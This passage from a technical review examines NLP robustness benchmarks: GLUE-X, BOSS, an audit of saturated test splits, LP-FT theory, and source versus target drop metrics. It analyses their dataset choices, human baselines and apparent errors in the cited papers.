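| BERT | 21.91% (109M) | – | 20.97% (335M) |

In all seven families, the largest version has the smallest relative drop. The spread within ELECTRA is 4.8 points, compared with 6.6 across all 19 models. The architecture claim does hold in comparisons across families. ELECTRA-base beats GPT-2's largest version on GLUE-X with a seventh of the parameters, and ALBERT-base, with only 12 million parameters, scores 65.30, about the same as BERT-large's 65.80. But the families also differ in their pretraining text and task, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture.

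The effect of model size also differs from what Hendrycks and colleagues saw between SST-2 and IMDb, where BERT Large lost slightly more performance than BERT Base. That result comes from a single pair of datasets, so GLUE-X is better evidence about models of this generation, which all date from 2020 or earlier.

### Linear probing then fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with two alternatives on MNLI, using RoBERTa-base. The classifier consists of the pretrained network, which turns a text into a list of numbers called features, and the head, a new final layer that turns the features into a label. Linear probing trains only the head. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) trains the head first, then all the weights together.

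The argument that this order helps with distribution shift comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. In ordinary fine-tuning the head starts with random weights, and while it is still making large errors, training also changes the features. But it changes them mostly for inputs like the training data. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a simplified network that predicts $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ produces the features and $v$ is the head. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the correct answers in $Y$, the gradient of the squared error $L$ with respect to $B$ is

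$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If an input $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. It follows that $(\nabla_B L)u = 0$, so the features $Bu$ never change. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features of the training inputs and no longer fits $Bu$.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, the pretrained network supplies one feature, $x_1 + x_2$, and $x_2 = 0$ in all the training data. Linear probing finds a head of 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps from a head of 0 ends with the feature $1.60x_1 + x_2$ and a head of 1.25. Their product is $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is correct on the training data but wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't 0. LP-FT starts fine-tuning with a head of 2, where the error is already zero, so the feature doesn't change.

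Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on ten shifts between image datasets.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On MNLI, linear probing did badly both ID and OOD. LP-FT was slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, a much smaller gain than on images. Yang and colleagues suggest that frozen features limit the model because language tasks are more complex than image classification. A more specific explanation is possible, since Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes that the pretrained features already suit the task, and RoBERTa's may not suit MNLI. RoBERTa learned by filling in missing words, which doesn't require features that let a single layer tell whether one sentence entails another. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning could beat linear probing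 OOD when the features came from a weaker pretrained model. The GLUE-X result covers only one task, however, so it doesn't show how much LP-FT helps language models in general.

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) offers a second reason why LP-FT changes features less. Using a first-order approximation of training, Tomihari and Sato found that the head's weights in transformers grow much larger during linear probing than during fine-tuning. With a large head, a small change in the features produces a large change in the output, so fine-tuning can correct the remaining errors without altering the features much. One side effect is that the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies less well. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, easily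 repairs this.

### Whether robust models rely on the same words as people

Yang and colleagues also examined whether the words a model relies on help explain its robustness. Two annotators marked the words that justified the label in 6,000 reviews from each of IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. To find the words a model relied on, the researchers removed phrases of up to three tokens and measured how much the model's score for the correct label fell. In "This movie was so unbelievably bad", removing "movie" should make little difference to a model that has learned the task properly. The researchers then measured the overlap between the model's words and the annotators' with an F1 score.

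The overlap was low for every model and wasn't consistently higher for more robust models. ELECTRA-small had the highest overlap (20.5) and RoBERTa-large the lowest (11.5), yet RoBERTa-large did better on the OOD reviews (93.1 against 89.4). On NLI, where Yang and colleagues used existing human explanations for SNLI, RoBERTa-large had the second-highest overlap of the 19 models, and all the scores were between 30.9 and 35.0.

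The match may be poor on reviews because a long review usually contains several words that reveal its sentiment. If a model uses all of them, removing one barely changes its prediction, so this method would rate none of them as important. The overlap score may therefore penalise models for using more of the evidence.

### How people did on the same tests

GLUE-X mainly compares ELECTRA-large's score of 74.62 with a human score of 80.14. Yang and colleagues hired annotators through a crowdsourcing company, and all the annotators had a degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country. To imitate the models' situation, they gave the annotators instructions and a few examples from the in-distribution dataset, then asked them to label 1,000 examples from each out-of-distribution dataset. Two people labelled each example, except in SICK, where ten did.

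Yang and colleagues report a human ID score of 87.10, which matches the 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman had measured on GLUE with different people. The table shows the task scores from both studies alongside those of ELECTRA-large. When GLUE uses two metrics for a task, the score is their average.

| Task (metric) | ELECTRA-large, ID | ELECTRA-large, OOD | People, ID | People, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
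| SST-2 (accuracy) | 97.3 | 94.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 89.3 | 76.9 | 92.0 | 84.1 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 93.7 | 80.4 | 91.2 | 81.1 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 88.5 | 78.7 | 93.6 | 86.5 |
| MRPC (accuracy and F1) | 92.6 | 70.0 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| QQP (accuracy and F1) | 89.8 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| STS-B (correlation) | 88.1 | 81.1 | 92.7 | 80.3 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 74.3 | 37.9 | 66.4 | 59.0 |

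Human scores were about ten points lower on the new test sets for QNLI than on the original, and twelve points lower for STS-B, so the new sets are probably harder or have noisier labels, regardless of what a model learned in training. ELECTRA-large lost thirteen points on QNLI but only seven on STS-B. On QQP, a paraphrase task whose labels are hard to explain, people instead scored higher on the replacement sets than on the original. ELECTRA-large had learned QQP's labelling rule in training, and that rule was much less useful on test sets with labels from other sources.

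The two sets of human scores aren't strictly comparable. Nangia and Bowman took a majority vote of five people, which should be more accurate than labels from two. Their average of 87.1 also includes WNLI, a task that people did very well on and that GLUE-X omits. Their average on the other eight tasks is 85.9, which reduces the relative drop in human scores to 6.7%. Yang and colleagues report a drop of 7.82%, although their two averages, 87.10 and 80.14, give 7.99%.

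People outscore ELECTRA-large by an average of 5.52 points on GLUE-X, but the gap varies widely across the eight tasks. CoLA contributes 2.64 of those points, because people lead by 21 points there and each task counts for an eighth of the average. RTE, MRPC and QQP together contribute another 2.30, but according to a footnote in the published paper, the human scores for exactly these three tasks were still being adjusted. The other four tasks contribute only about 0.6 points, and ELECTRA-large outscores people on two of them, SST-2 and STS-B.

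Other parts of the paper show signs of that adjustment. The main results table and the introduction both give a human average of 80.14, but an appendix table has different human scores for the three unsettled tasks. Those scores would make the average 81.31, the figure that Yang and colleagues gave in an earlier version. In the discussion, they put the human lead at 6.69 points, which is 81.31 minus 74.62. People did better overall with either average, but the size of their lead is uncertain by at least a point.

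### Averaging unlike tests

Part of CoLA's weight comes from its metric. Guessing scores 0 on Matthews correlation but 50 on accuracy in a balanced two-label task, while a perfect score is 100 on both. If Grammar Test had equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and errors fell equally on both, ELECTRA-large's 37.85 would correspond to an accuracy of 68.9% and the human 58.98 to 79.5%. Scoring the same answers by accuracy would then reduce CoLA's contribution to the human lead from 2.6 points to 1.3.

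Relative drops have the same problem. A model that falls from 90% accuracy to 50% on a balanced two-label test is doing no better than chance, but its relative drop is only 44%. The same decline is a 100% drop in Matthews correlation. ELECTRA-large's relative drop is 49% on CoLA and under 3% on SST-2, so its overall drop of 16.33% is far from both.

Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast between these two tasks to the size of the shift, and say that CoLA's test set differs most from its training data. Their own measurements are evidence against this. They used RoBERTa-base to turn each text into features, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy between datasets, a distance that is 0 when there is no detectable difference. The distance is 0.23 between CoLA and Grammar Test, one of the smallest in the benchmark, and 1.1 to 2.4 between SST-2 and its four test sets. Since models did well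 on the more distant reviews and badly on the grammar exercises, the drop on CoLA is more likely due to difficulty or a different idea of what counts as "acceptable" than to unfamiliar text. Yuan and colleagues' complaint about easy shifts also applies best to SST-2.

Averaging within a task can hide as much variation as averaging across tasks. ELECTRA-large's 76.9 on MNLI is an average over MNLI's mismatched section, SNLI and SICK. Models usually score about as well on the mismatched section as on the matched one. If ELECTRA-large did too, and the three test sets count equally, it averaged only about 71 on SNLI and SICK.

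The average is more useful for comparing models, since every model is evaluated on the same tests. ELECTRA-large, T5-large and RoBERTa-large have the three best Friedman ranks OOD and the three highest averages, so their lead doesn't depend on CoLA's scale. Models that scored higher on GLUE generally also did better on GLUE-X, though not on every task.

How robust a model appears on GLUE-X depends heavily on which test sets go into the average. In the earlier version, Yang and colleagues tested paraphrase models partly on entailment datasets (RTE and HANS) and RTE models partly on paraphrase datasets. Both kinds of task have two labels, but the labels mean different things. For example, "two dogs are running" entails "some animals are moving" but isn't a paraphrase of it. ELECTRA-large scored 53.6 on the test sets for MRPC and 60.9 on those for QQP, and its overall average was 11.63 points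 below the human average. For the published version, Yang and colleagues replaced the mismatched sets with SciTail and Twitter and added Flipkart to the review test sets. ELECTRA-large's scores rose to 70.0 on MRPC and 77.2 on QQP, and its overall gap to humans fell to 5.52 points.

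## Choosing test sets that are different and difficult

Yuan and colleagues criticize the makers of GLUE-X for choosing test sets mainly by popularity. They also reviewed 25 earlier studies of robustness and concluded that the shifts in this literature are commonly too mild. Nine of the 25 covered sentiment, and at least six of those nine used both IMDb and SST (the collection behind SST-2), which are both film reviews. Their alternative is BOSS, a suite of 20 datasets for five tasks, which they built by following three rules:

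1. The ID dataset should be large and varied, so that a model can learn the task from it.
2. The OOD datasets should differ from the ID dataset and from one another.
3. Among the datasets that remain, the builder should prefer those that cause the largest fall in score.

The reason given for the third rule is that an easy shift can't measure progress. If a model scores 91% on both the ID and the OOD test, a method for improving robustness has no gap to close, so the OOD test can't show whether the method works.

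### Measuring how different two datasets are

For the second rule, Yuan and colleagues consider where the texts come from and also compute a similarity score. They use SimCSE, a network whose developers trained it to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It turns each text $x$ into a vector $e(x)$. They average the vectors in each dataset and take the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

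$$c_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} e(x) \qquad \text{similarity}(A,B) = 100 \cdot \frac{c_A \cdot c_B}{\lVert c_A\rVert \, \lVert c_B\rVert}$$

The score is 100 when the averages point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. SST and IMDb score 84.62 against each other, while SNLI (image captions) and ContractNLI (legal contracts) score −7.17.

Averaging discards a lot of information, so a dataset that covers many topics can have the same average as one that covers a single topic between them. The score also leaves out the labels and, for two tasks, part of the input, since Yuan and colleagues compared only the premises for NLI and only the passages for question answering. AdvQA, for example, has a similarity of 96.29 to SQuAD, even though people wrote its questions, based on SQuAD, to defeat models and they are much harder.

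### Sentiment, step by step

Yuan and colleagues started with seven sentiment datasets. Amazon, DSC and Yelp contain product and business reviews, IMDb and SST contain film reviews, SemEval contains tweets, and DynaSent contains sentences collected partly by looking for ones that fool classifiers.

Amazon is the ID dataset because it is large and covers 29 kinds of product. Only reviews with one, three or five stars are used, labeled negative, neutral and positive respectively. The training set is a sample of 10,000 reviews per label.

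The second rule removes DSC and Yelp, which come from the same kind of source as Amazon. It also allows only one of the two film datasets, because they are similar. To decide between them, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on the Amazon reviews and tested it on the remaining candidates.

| Test set | Accuracy of T5-large trained on Amazon |
|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | 90.94% |
| IMDb | 92.69% |
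| SST | 75.16% |
| SemEval | 49.90% |
| DynaSent | 47.38% |

T5-large did slightly better on IMDb than on Amazon, so the benchmark excludes IMDb and keeps SST. The final shift is from Amazon to SST, SemEval and DynaSent.

The comparison between IMDb and SST isn't quite fair, though, because IMDb has only positive and negative reviews, while this version of SST also has neutral sentences, which are usually the hardest to classify. The extra label probably accounts for some of the 17.5-point difference. "Neutral" may also mean different things in different datasets. A three-star product review often mixes praise with complaints, but a neutral tweet may report a fact. A model that has learned the first meaning will make errors on SemEval that have little to do with the style of tweets.

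### The twenty datasets

Yuan and colleagues used the same procedure to choose four more ID datasets and twelve more OOD datasets. The scores in their June 2023 preprint are for T5-large, except for entity recognition, where they used DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two.

| Task | ID dataset | ID score | OOD datasets and scores |
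|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon | 90.94 | DynaSent 47.38, SemEval 49.90, SST 75.16 |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments | 87.15 | AdvCivil 57.47, Implicit Hate 63.77, ToxiGen 68.83 |
| NLI | MNLI | 89.40 | ANLI 36.19, ContractNLI 37.06, WANLI 63.32 |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD | 79.89 | CoNLL 69.10, E-NER 48.01, WNUT 45.45 |
| Extractive question answering | SQuAD | 93.14 | AdvQA 51.19, NewsQA 63.77, SearchQA 37.47 |

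The OOD datasets mix the kinds of test that Li and colleagues wanted to keep apart. Some are ordinary text from another source, such as the legal documents in E-NER and the social media posts in WNUT. Others are designed to make models fail. Yuan and colleagues wanted an adversarial dataset of this kind for each task and found one for sentiment (DynaSent), NLI (ANLI) and question answering (AdvQA). For toxicity, they made AdvCivil by using an attack program to add typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments. Three annotators then removed examples that had become meaningless or no longer matched their label.

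Yuan and colleagues used some judgement in applying the rules. They set no fixed limit on similarity. They considered Natural Questions too similar to SQuAD at 73.5, but accepted CoNLL, whose similarity to Few-NERD was 73.76. They also kept AdvCivil, AdvQA and WANLI, which are far more similar to their ID datasets (95.17, 96.29 and 85.23), because their makers had based them on the ID data. For toxicity detection, they put difficulty ahead of difference. Implicit Hate and HSOL both contain tweets, so they could keep only one. HSOL was less similar to Civil Comments (50.96 against 69.05), but they chose Implicit Hate, on which T5-large scored 12 points lower, for its harder, implicit forms of abuse.

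Similarity was a poor guide to difficulty. Of the seven candidates for question answering, SQuAD Shifts, the four new test sets that Miller and colleagues collected, was the least similar to SQuAD (with a similarity score of 42.83) but also the easiest, with an F1 of 89.02. AdvQA was the most similar and the second hardest. Yuan and colleagues left SQuAD Shifts out because performance fell so little, but it is the only candidate whose collectors repeated SQuAD's annotation process, so its drop is the easiest to interpret.

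### Five methods for improving robustness

Yuan and colleagues next used BOSS to test five methods that researchers had proposed for making fine-tuned models more robust. The averages below are calculated from the scores on the OOD datasets.

| Method | What it changes in training | Average change from ordinary fine-tuning | OOD datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the word vectors | +0.9 | 9 of 15 |
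| Label smoothing | Sets a target slightly below full certainty | −0.2 | 7 of 15 |
| Focal loss | Gives more weight to examples the model finds hard | −0.4 | 8 of 15 |
| EDA | Adds copies of examples with words replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted | −1.9 | 2 of 6 |
| Ensemble | Trains alongside a weak model that is meant to absorb the shortcuts | −10.5 | 1 of 9 |

The last two methods don't apply to entity recognition or question answering. EDA's average also leaves out toxicity, because the preprint lists the same four toxicity scores for EDA as for ordinary fine-tuning, almost certainly by mistake.

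Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline. FreeLB was the most effective method, but no method improved every dataset within a task. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they likewise report that none of the five methods gives a significant improvement.

The ensemble reduced accuracy on Amazon's own test set from 90.94% to 50.72%, so training probably went wrong, and its OOD scores are weak evidence about the idea behind it. It also has the same score, 17.79, on both ContractNLI and WANLI, which looks like another copying error. EDA reduced accuracy on MNLI from 89.40% to 65.57%. This is easier to explain, because deleting or swapping a word can change whether a premise entails a hypothesis, while EDA keeps the old label.

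The small advantage of FreeLB, the best method, is also uncertain. Its largest gain was 6.1 points on AdvCivil, which has only 823 examples. That gain is relative to a score of 57.47 for ordinary fine-tuning, but elsewhere the preprint gives what should be the same score as 50.67. The 6.8-point difference between these baselines is larger than the gain. Without AdvCivil, FreeLB's average gain is about half a point.

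A test set can be too hard, as well as too easy, to compare methods. On ANLI, where guessing among the three labels gives about 33%, ordinary fine-tuning and all five methods scored between 34.5% and 36.5%. ContractNLI has a similar problem: two models that Yuan and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning both scored exactly 46.29%, probably by giving nearly every pair the same answer. T5-large scored lower than that after fine-tuning on MNLI, and EDA's apparent gain of nine points only raised it to 46.25%. Premises average 1,674 words in ContractNLI, compared with 19 in MNLI. If the software cut off long inputs, as is common with T5, the model often didn't receive the relevant clause.

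### Which older tests still cause a drop

Yuan and colleagues selected the shifts that BOSS covers. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) instead audited the pairs of training and test sets that researchers were already using, to find out how useful they were. Gupta and colleagues reviewed 177 papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2020 to 2022 and kept 13 training datasets that appeared in at least four papers with an OOD or challenge-set evaluation. This left 101 pairs, or "splits".

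They then fine-tuned 19 models from five families on these training sets. The smallest was T5-Small, with 60 million parameters, and the largest was OPT-13B. They averaged results over three training runs for all but the largest models. They counted a split as no longer useful for studying OOD robustness if any model scored over 90% on the ID test and lost no more than 3 points on the OOD test.

Fourteen splits met this condition. Going by the full results, eight of them are for sentiment and six for NLI. They include several that earlier benchmarks rely on:

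| Training set | Test set | Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | T5-11B | 95.99% | 97.45% |
| SST-2 | Amazon | T5-11B | 95.99% | 95.73% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | T5-11B | 95.99% | 95.30% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | DeBERTa-v3-Base | 91.41% | 91.09% |
| MNLI | SNLI | T5-11B | 91.46% | 90.16% |

Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, and also did the reverse. In GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues used the first three test sets for sentiment and SNLI for NLI. Older models such as BERT Base did lose accuracy on some of these pairs, and later ones mostly don't, so the 2023 results don't contradict the drops reported earlier.

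The condition is lenient because one success among 19 models is enough. But in most of the fourteen splits, a small model also met it, so the result doesn't depend on unusually large models. The condition also leaves some splits undecided. If a model scores 75% on both tests, its accuracy doesn't drop, but a drop might appear once ID accuracy improves.

Researchers still use some of the saturated pairs. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026), a study of training small models to imitate large ones, tests MNLI-trained models on SNLI and SST-2-trained models on Yelp. It also includes harder tests such as HANS and NewsQA. On the first two pairs, a small drop in performance is weak evidence that a new training method works, since ordinary fine-tuning of a good model can give the same result.

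### Which tests still defeated fine-tuned models

Gupta and colleagues also looked for tests that remained difficult. They considered only models that scored at least 85% on the ID test and reported the best result among them.

| Test set | Task | Best score | Points below the same model's ID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 3 | NLI | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS-QQP | Paraphrase identification | 50.9 | 42.2 |
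| ANLI, round 2 | NLI | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| Quoref | Question answering | 64.1 | 27.7 |
| ANLI, round 1 | NLI | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| Natural Questions | Question answering | 66.5 | 26.4 |
| NewsQA | Question answering | 66.6 | 24.9 |
| HANS, unbroken run of words | NLI | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, complete grammatical unit | NLI | 71.2 | 21.1 |

Over three rounds of data collection for ANLI, people wrote hypotheses to fool increasingly strong models. PAWS-QQP applies the word-scrambling method of PAWS to Quora questions.

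Progress on HANS was uneven. The best model scored 98.9% on its general word-overlap pairs, so that shortcut no longer misled every model. On the two narrower types, no model scored much above 70%, compared with 50% for always answering "entailment". In sentiment analysis, by contrast, challenge sets were mostly no longer difficult. The best model scored 95.7% on IMDb reviews that experts had edited slightly to reverse their sentiment.

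Models that were accurate on the usual test still failed simpler ones. Gupta and colleagues gave 53 short tests of basic abilities, such as handling negation and synonyms, to the models trained on QQP. Every model scored over 89% on QQP, but each scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the short tests. Larger models generally did better, though the improvement levelled off, and on some tests the next larger model did worse.

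Better training data may help more than a larger model. When Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, a dataset that crowdworkers and a language model produced together, the model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test set. But it had no serious drop on any part of HANS, or on two other NLI challenge sets where models trained on MNLI or SNLI had done poorly. The shortcut in the older datasets therefore seems to explain a good part of those failures, as McCoy and colleagues' experiment with extra training pairs also suggested.

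ANLI has since become much easier for the strongest models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7, a model that reasons before it answers, averaged 77.9% over the three rounds. This isn't directly comparable with 49.6% on round 3 alone, and Grok was not one of the fine-tuned models the audit focused on. When the researchers removed the nouns, Grok kept 38% of its above-chance performance, so part of its score doesn't depend on reading the complete sentences.

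### Does choosing hard tests decide the result in advance?

If a benchmark builder keeps the datasets on which a model does badly, it is no surprise that the model does badly on the benchmark. The size of this effect in BOSS can be estimated from the scores of the datasets that Yuan and colleagues rejected:

| Task | Average drop on the three chosen datasets | Average drop on all OOD candidates |
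|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 23.8 | 14.9 (7 datasets) |
| NLI | 43.9 | 26.5 (7 datasets) |
| Named entity recognition | 25.7 | 22.6 (4 datasets) |
| Extractive question answering | 42.3 | 28.4 (7 datasets) |

The third rule explains only part of the difference, since BOSS also excluded some datasets because of their source or similarity. But the choice of datasets clearly makes the average drop in accuracy much larger, so BOSS, like WILDS, doesn't measure how much accuracy a model typically loses on new text.

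The second part of the objection is that the benchmark is tied to T5-large, the model that Yuan and colleagues used for most of the selection. Suppose the drop of model $f$ on dataset $j$ has two parts:

$$d_{fj} = s_j + m_{fj}$$

Here $s_j$ is the difficulty that all models share and $m_{fj}$ is the difficulty specific to the model. Choosing datasets where T5-large has a large drop tends to select those where both are large. A different model has the same $s_j$ on these datasets but a different $m_{fj}$, so its average drop on them should be smaller.

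The results show some sign of this. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-3B, which is about four times as large as T5-large, on the same ID data. It scored 2.8 points higher than T5-large on average over the twelve OOD datasets outside entity recognition, though its ID scores were almost the same. The largest gains were on ANLI (from 36.19 to 45.97), ContractNLI (37.06 to 44.57) and AdvQA (51.19 to 57.48). Part of the gain may be a real benefit of size, and these results aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

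Models other than T5-large also fail on these test sets. T5-3B scored more than 35 points lower on AdvQA than on SQuAD and more than 44 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI. In the audit, none of the models from five families did well on ANLI, and the best F1 on NewsQA was 66.6, close to the 63.77 that Yuan and colleagues measured. The order of difficulty is less consistent across model generations. T5-large scored 53 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI, while Grok 4.7 scored higher on ANLI (77.9% against 71.8%). However, the researchers tested Grok 4.7 on only 400 items per task.

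The selection does less harm to comparisons between methods, and it may even strengthen the main finding. Ordinary fine-tuning did badly on the selected datasets, which slightly favors any alternative, yet the alternatives still did not outperform it by much.

A more serious worry is that models can fail on a dataset because its labels are wrong, and adversarial edits are the extreme case. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel MNLI examples that five attack programs had edited. For three of the programs, the edit had changed the correct label in about 40% of cases, so the attacked model's new answer was often not an error. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but its error rate, which Gupta and colleagues put at 10–20%, is too low to explain the whole figure. The annotators who checked AdvCivil guarded against this problem.

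*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which reuses BOSS's sentiment and toxicity datasets, goes further and defines OOD data as the parts of other datasets on which the ID model struggles. Taken literally, this would mean that a perfectly robust model has no OOD data. The paper also includes a test that doesn't depend on the model failing, in which each ID example is paired with a version rewritten in another style. Any difference in accuracy should then come mainly from the style.

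The third rule would be safer with a check on whether people can solve the chosen datasets. Miller and colleagues used human readers for this, but Yuan and colleagues report no human scores for BOSS. A 56-point drop on SearchQA could therefore reflect weak generalization, ambiguous questions or a dataset that is hard even for a model trained on it.

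## Scoring the drop against the source or the target

The absolute drop compares scores on two different tests, so it can't show whether the model transfers badly or the new test is harder. Calderon and colleagues add a second measure that keeps the test the same and changes the training data.

### Source drop, target drop and in-domain difference

Suppose researchers fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on domain $S$ and another copy on domain $T$. Calderon and colleagues' measures use three scores:

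- $SS$: the copy trained on $S$, tested on held-out examples from $S$
- $TT$: the copy trained on $T$, tested on held-out examples from $T$
- $ST$: the copy trained on $S$, tested on those same examples from $T$.

The source drop (SD) is the usual absolute drop in performance from the source domain to the target domain. The target drop (TD) is the performance gap on the target domain between the transferred model and a model trained on that domain. The in-domain difference (IDD) is the performance gap between the two models when each is tested on the domain it was trained on.

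$$SD = SS - ST \qquad TD = TT - ST \qquad IDD = SS - TT$$

Subtracting $TT$ from the source drop and adding it back shows how the three are related:

$$SD = (SS - TT) + (TT - ST) = IDD + TD$$

The source drop is therefore the sum of a part that reflects how much harder the target is and a part that reflects how badly the model transfers. (An appendix to the paper gives $TD = IDD - SD$, which is a slip. The correct rearrangement is $TD = SD - IDD$.)

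In Calderon and colleagues' example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and one trained on C scores 70 on C.

| Shift | $SS$ | $ST$ | $TT$ | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | 20 | −5 |

The model has the same source drop on B and C, but it scores only 5 points below a model trained on B when both are tested on B, and 5 points above a model trained on C when both are tested on C. Its source drop on C is therefore explained by C being a hard domain.

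### The four scenarios

Either drop can be positive or not, which gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Source drop | Target drop | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Positive | Positive | $ST$ is below both $SS$ and $TT$ |
| Observed | Positive | Not positive | $TT \le ST < SS$ |
| Unobserved | Not positive | Positive | $SS \le ST < TT$ |
| No Challenge | Not positive | Not positive | $ST$ is at least as high as both |

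The shift from A to B is Classic, and the shift from A to C is Observed. Reporting only source drops makes an Observed shift look like a robustness problem when it isn't one. It also hides the problem in an Unobserved shift, where the target is easy enough that the score doesn't fall even though the model does worse there than it could.

One of the product categories that Koh and colleagues considered for WILDS is a real Unobserved case. They fine-tuned BERT Base on Amazon reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. It predicted the star rating correctly for 75.4% of held-out reviews from those four categories. They then tested it on other categories and compared it in each one with a model trained on that category.

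| Target category | $ST$ | $TT$ | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet supplies | 76.8 | 78.8 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Clothing, shoes and jewelry | 75.2 | 83.0 | 0.2 | 7.8 |

On pet supplies, the model did slightly better than on its own categories, but a model trained on pet supplies did better still. For clothing, the source drop is about as small as the variation between repeated training runs, while the target drop is nearly 8 points. The signs of these two drops put clothing in the Classic row, along with shifts where the score falls sharply, so the scenario can't replace the two numbers.

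### Earlier versions of the target drop

Researchers in domain adaptation had been scoring models this way for years. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012) takes a measure called transfer loss from a 2011 paper by Glorot and others:

$$\text{transfer loss} = e(S,T) - e_b(T,T)$$

Here $e(S,T)$ is the error rate of a classifier trained on $S$ and tested on $T$, and $e_b(T,T)$ is the error rate of a baseline trained and tested on $T$. Since error is one minus accuracy, transfer loss is a target drop, except that the baseline is always the same linear model over word counts, whichever method is under test. A stronger model can therefore get a low or negative transfer loss just by being a better classifier. Calderon and colleagues avoid this by using the same model for $ST$ and $TT$.

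The 2012 paper averages a ratio, $e(S,T)/e_b(T,T)$, because a few very difficult shifts would dominate an average of differences. *Cross-Target Stance Classification with Self-Attention Networks* (2018) uses a similar ratio of F1 scores instead of errors, so higher values are better, unlike in the 2012 paper. Whether the ratio uses errors or scores affects how large a drop looks. For the shift from A to B, the ratio of errors is 25/20, a 25% increase, while the ratio of accuracies is 75/80, a decrease of about 6%.

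Koh and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that the in-distribution reference should use the test distribution. Otherwise, they pointed out, researchers can attribute a gap to the shift when it would remain even for a model trained entirely on that distribution.

### The benchmark and its fine-tuned results

Calderon and colleagues needed labelled training data in every domain to calculate target drops for many shifts, so they assembled a benchmark of seven tasks, each with several domains that can serve as source or target. With five domains, five training runs and 25 tests give 20 shifts, each with a source drop and a target drop. The study covers more than 14,000 domain shifts across 21 fine-tuned models and a group of prompted large language models. Outside the training domain, the prompted models often did better than the fine-tuned ones.

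The fine-tuned models lost accuracy on two tasks, but by very different amounts. One was aspect-based sentiment analysis, in which the model judges opinions about particular features, such as a laptop's battery, rather than a whole review.

| Task | RoBERTa-large, same domain | RoBERTa-large, other domains | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 73.31 | 49.42 | 23.89 |

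One plausible reason for the contrast is vocabulary. "Excellent" means much the same in a review of a book or a blender, but the features people praise in a laptop mostly differ from those they praise in a restaurant.

The table gives a single average drop per task because the average source drop and the average target drop are equal when every domain serves equally often as source and target. Reversing a shift reverses the sign of its in-domain difference:

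$$IDD(S \to T) = SS - TT = -\,IDD(T \to S)$$

The in-domain differences therefore cancel out in the average. BERT Base's results on ReCoRD, the news questions that Hendrycks and colleagues split by newspaper, are a small example of this.

| Shift | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to Daily Mail | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Daily Mail to CNN | −3.6 | −5.0 | 1.4 |
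| Average | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |

The two directions look opposite when scored by source drop, but their target drops are nearly identical. The second shift is another Unobserved case.

Differences in domain difficulty can't explain the average drop of 23.89 points on aspect-based sentiment, because each hard target is also a source for the other domains and the differences cancel. RoBERTa-large does transfer badly on this task. Most of the benchmarks in earlier sections test in only one direction, from a standard training set to a selection of others, so differences in difficulty don't cancel. If the chosen test sets are harder than the training set, the average drop includes all of that difference.

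### How much the in-domain difference explains

In-domain differences cancel in the average but can explain why the source drop is large for one pair of domains and small for another. Calderon and colleagues measured this with $R^2$, the share of the variation in source drop across shifts that the in-domain difference explains. They conclude that a move to a harder domain can often explain a large source drop.

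That conclusion doesn't fit the two sentiment tasks well. $R^2$ was only 0.34 for sentiment analysis and 0.27 for aspect-based sentiment analysis.

Some correlation is also built into the definitions, because the in-domain difference is one of the two terms that make up the source drop. If the two terms varied independently of each other, $R^2$ would be

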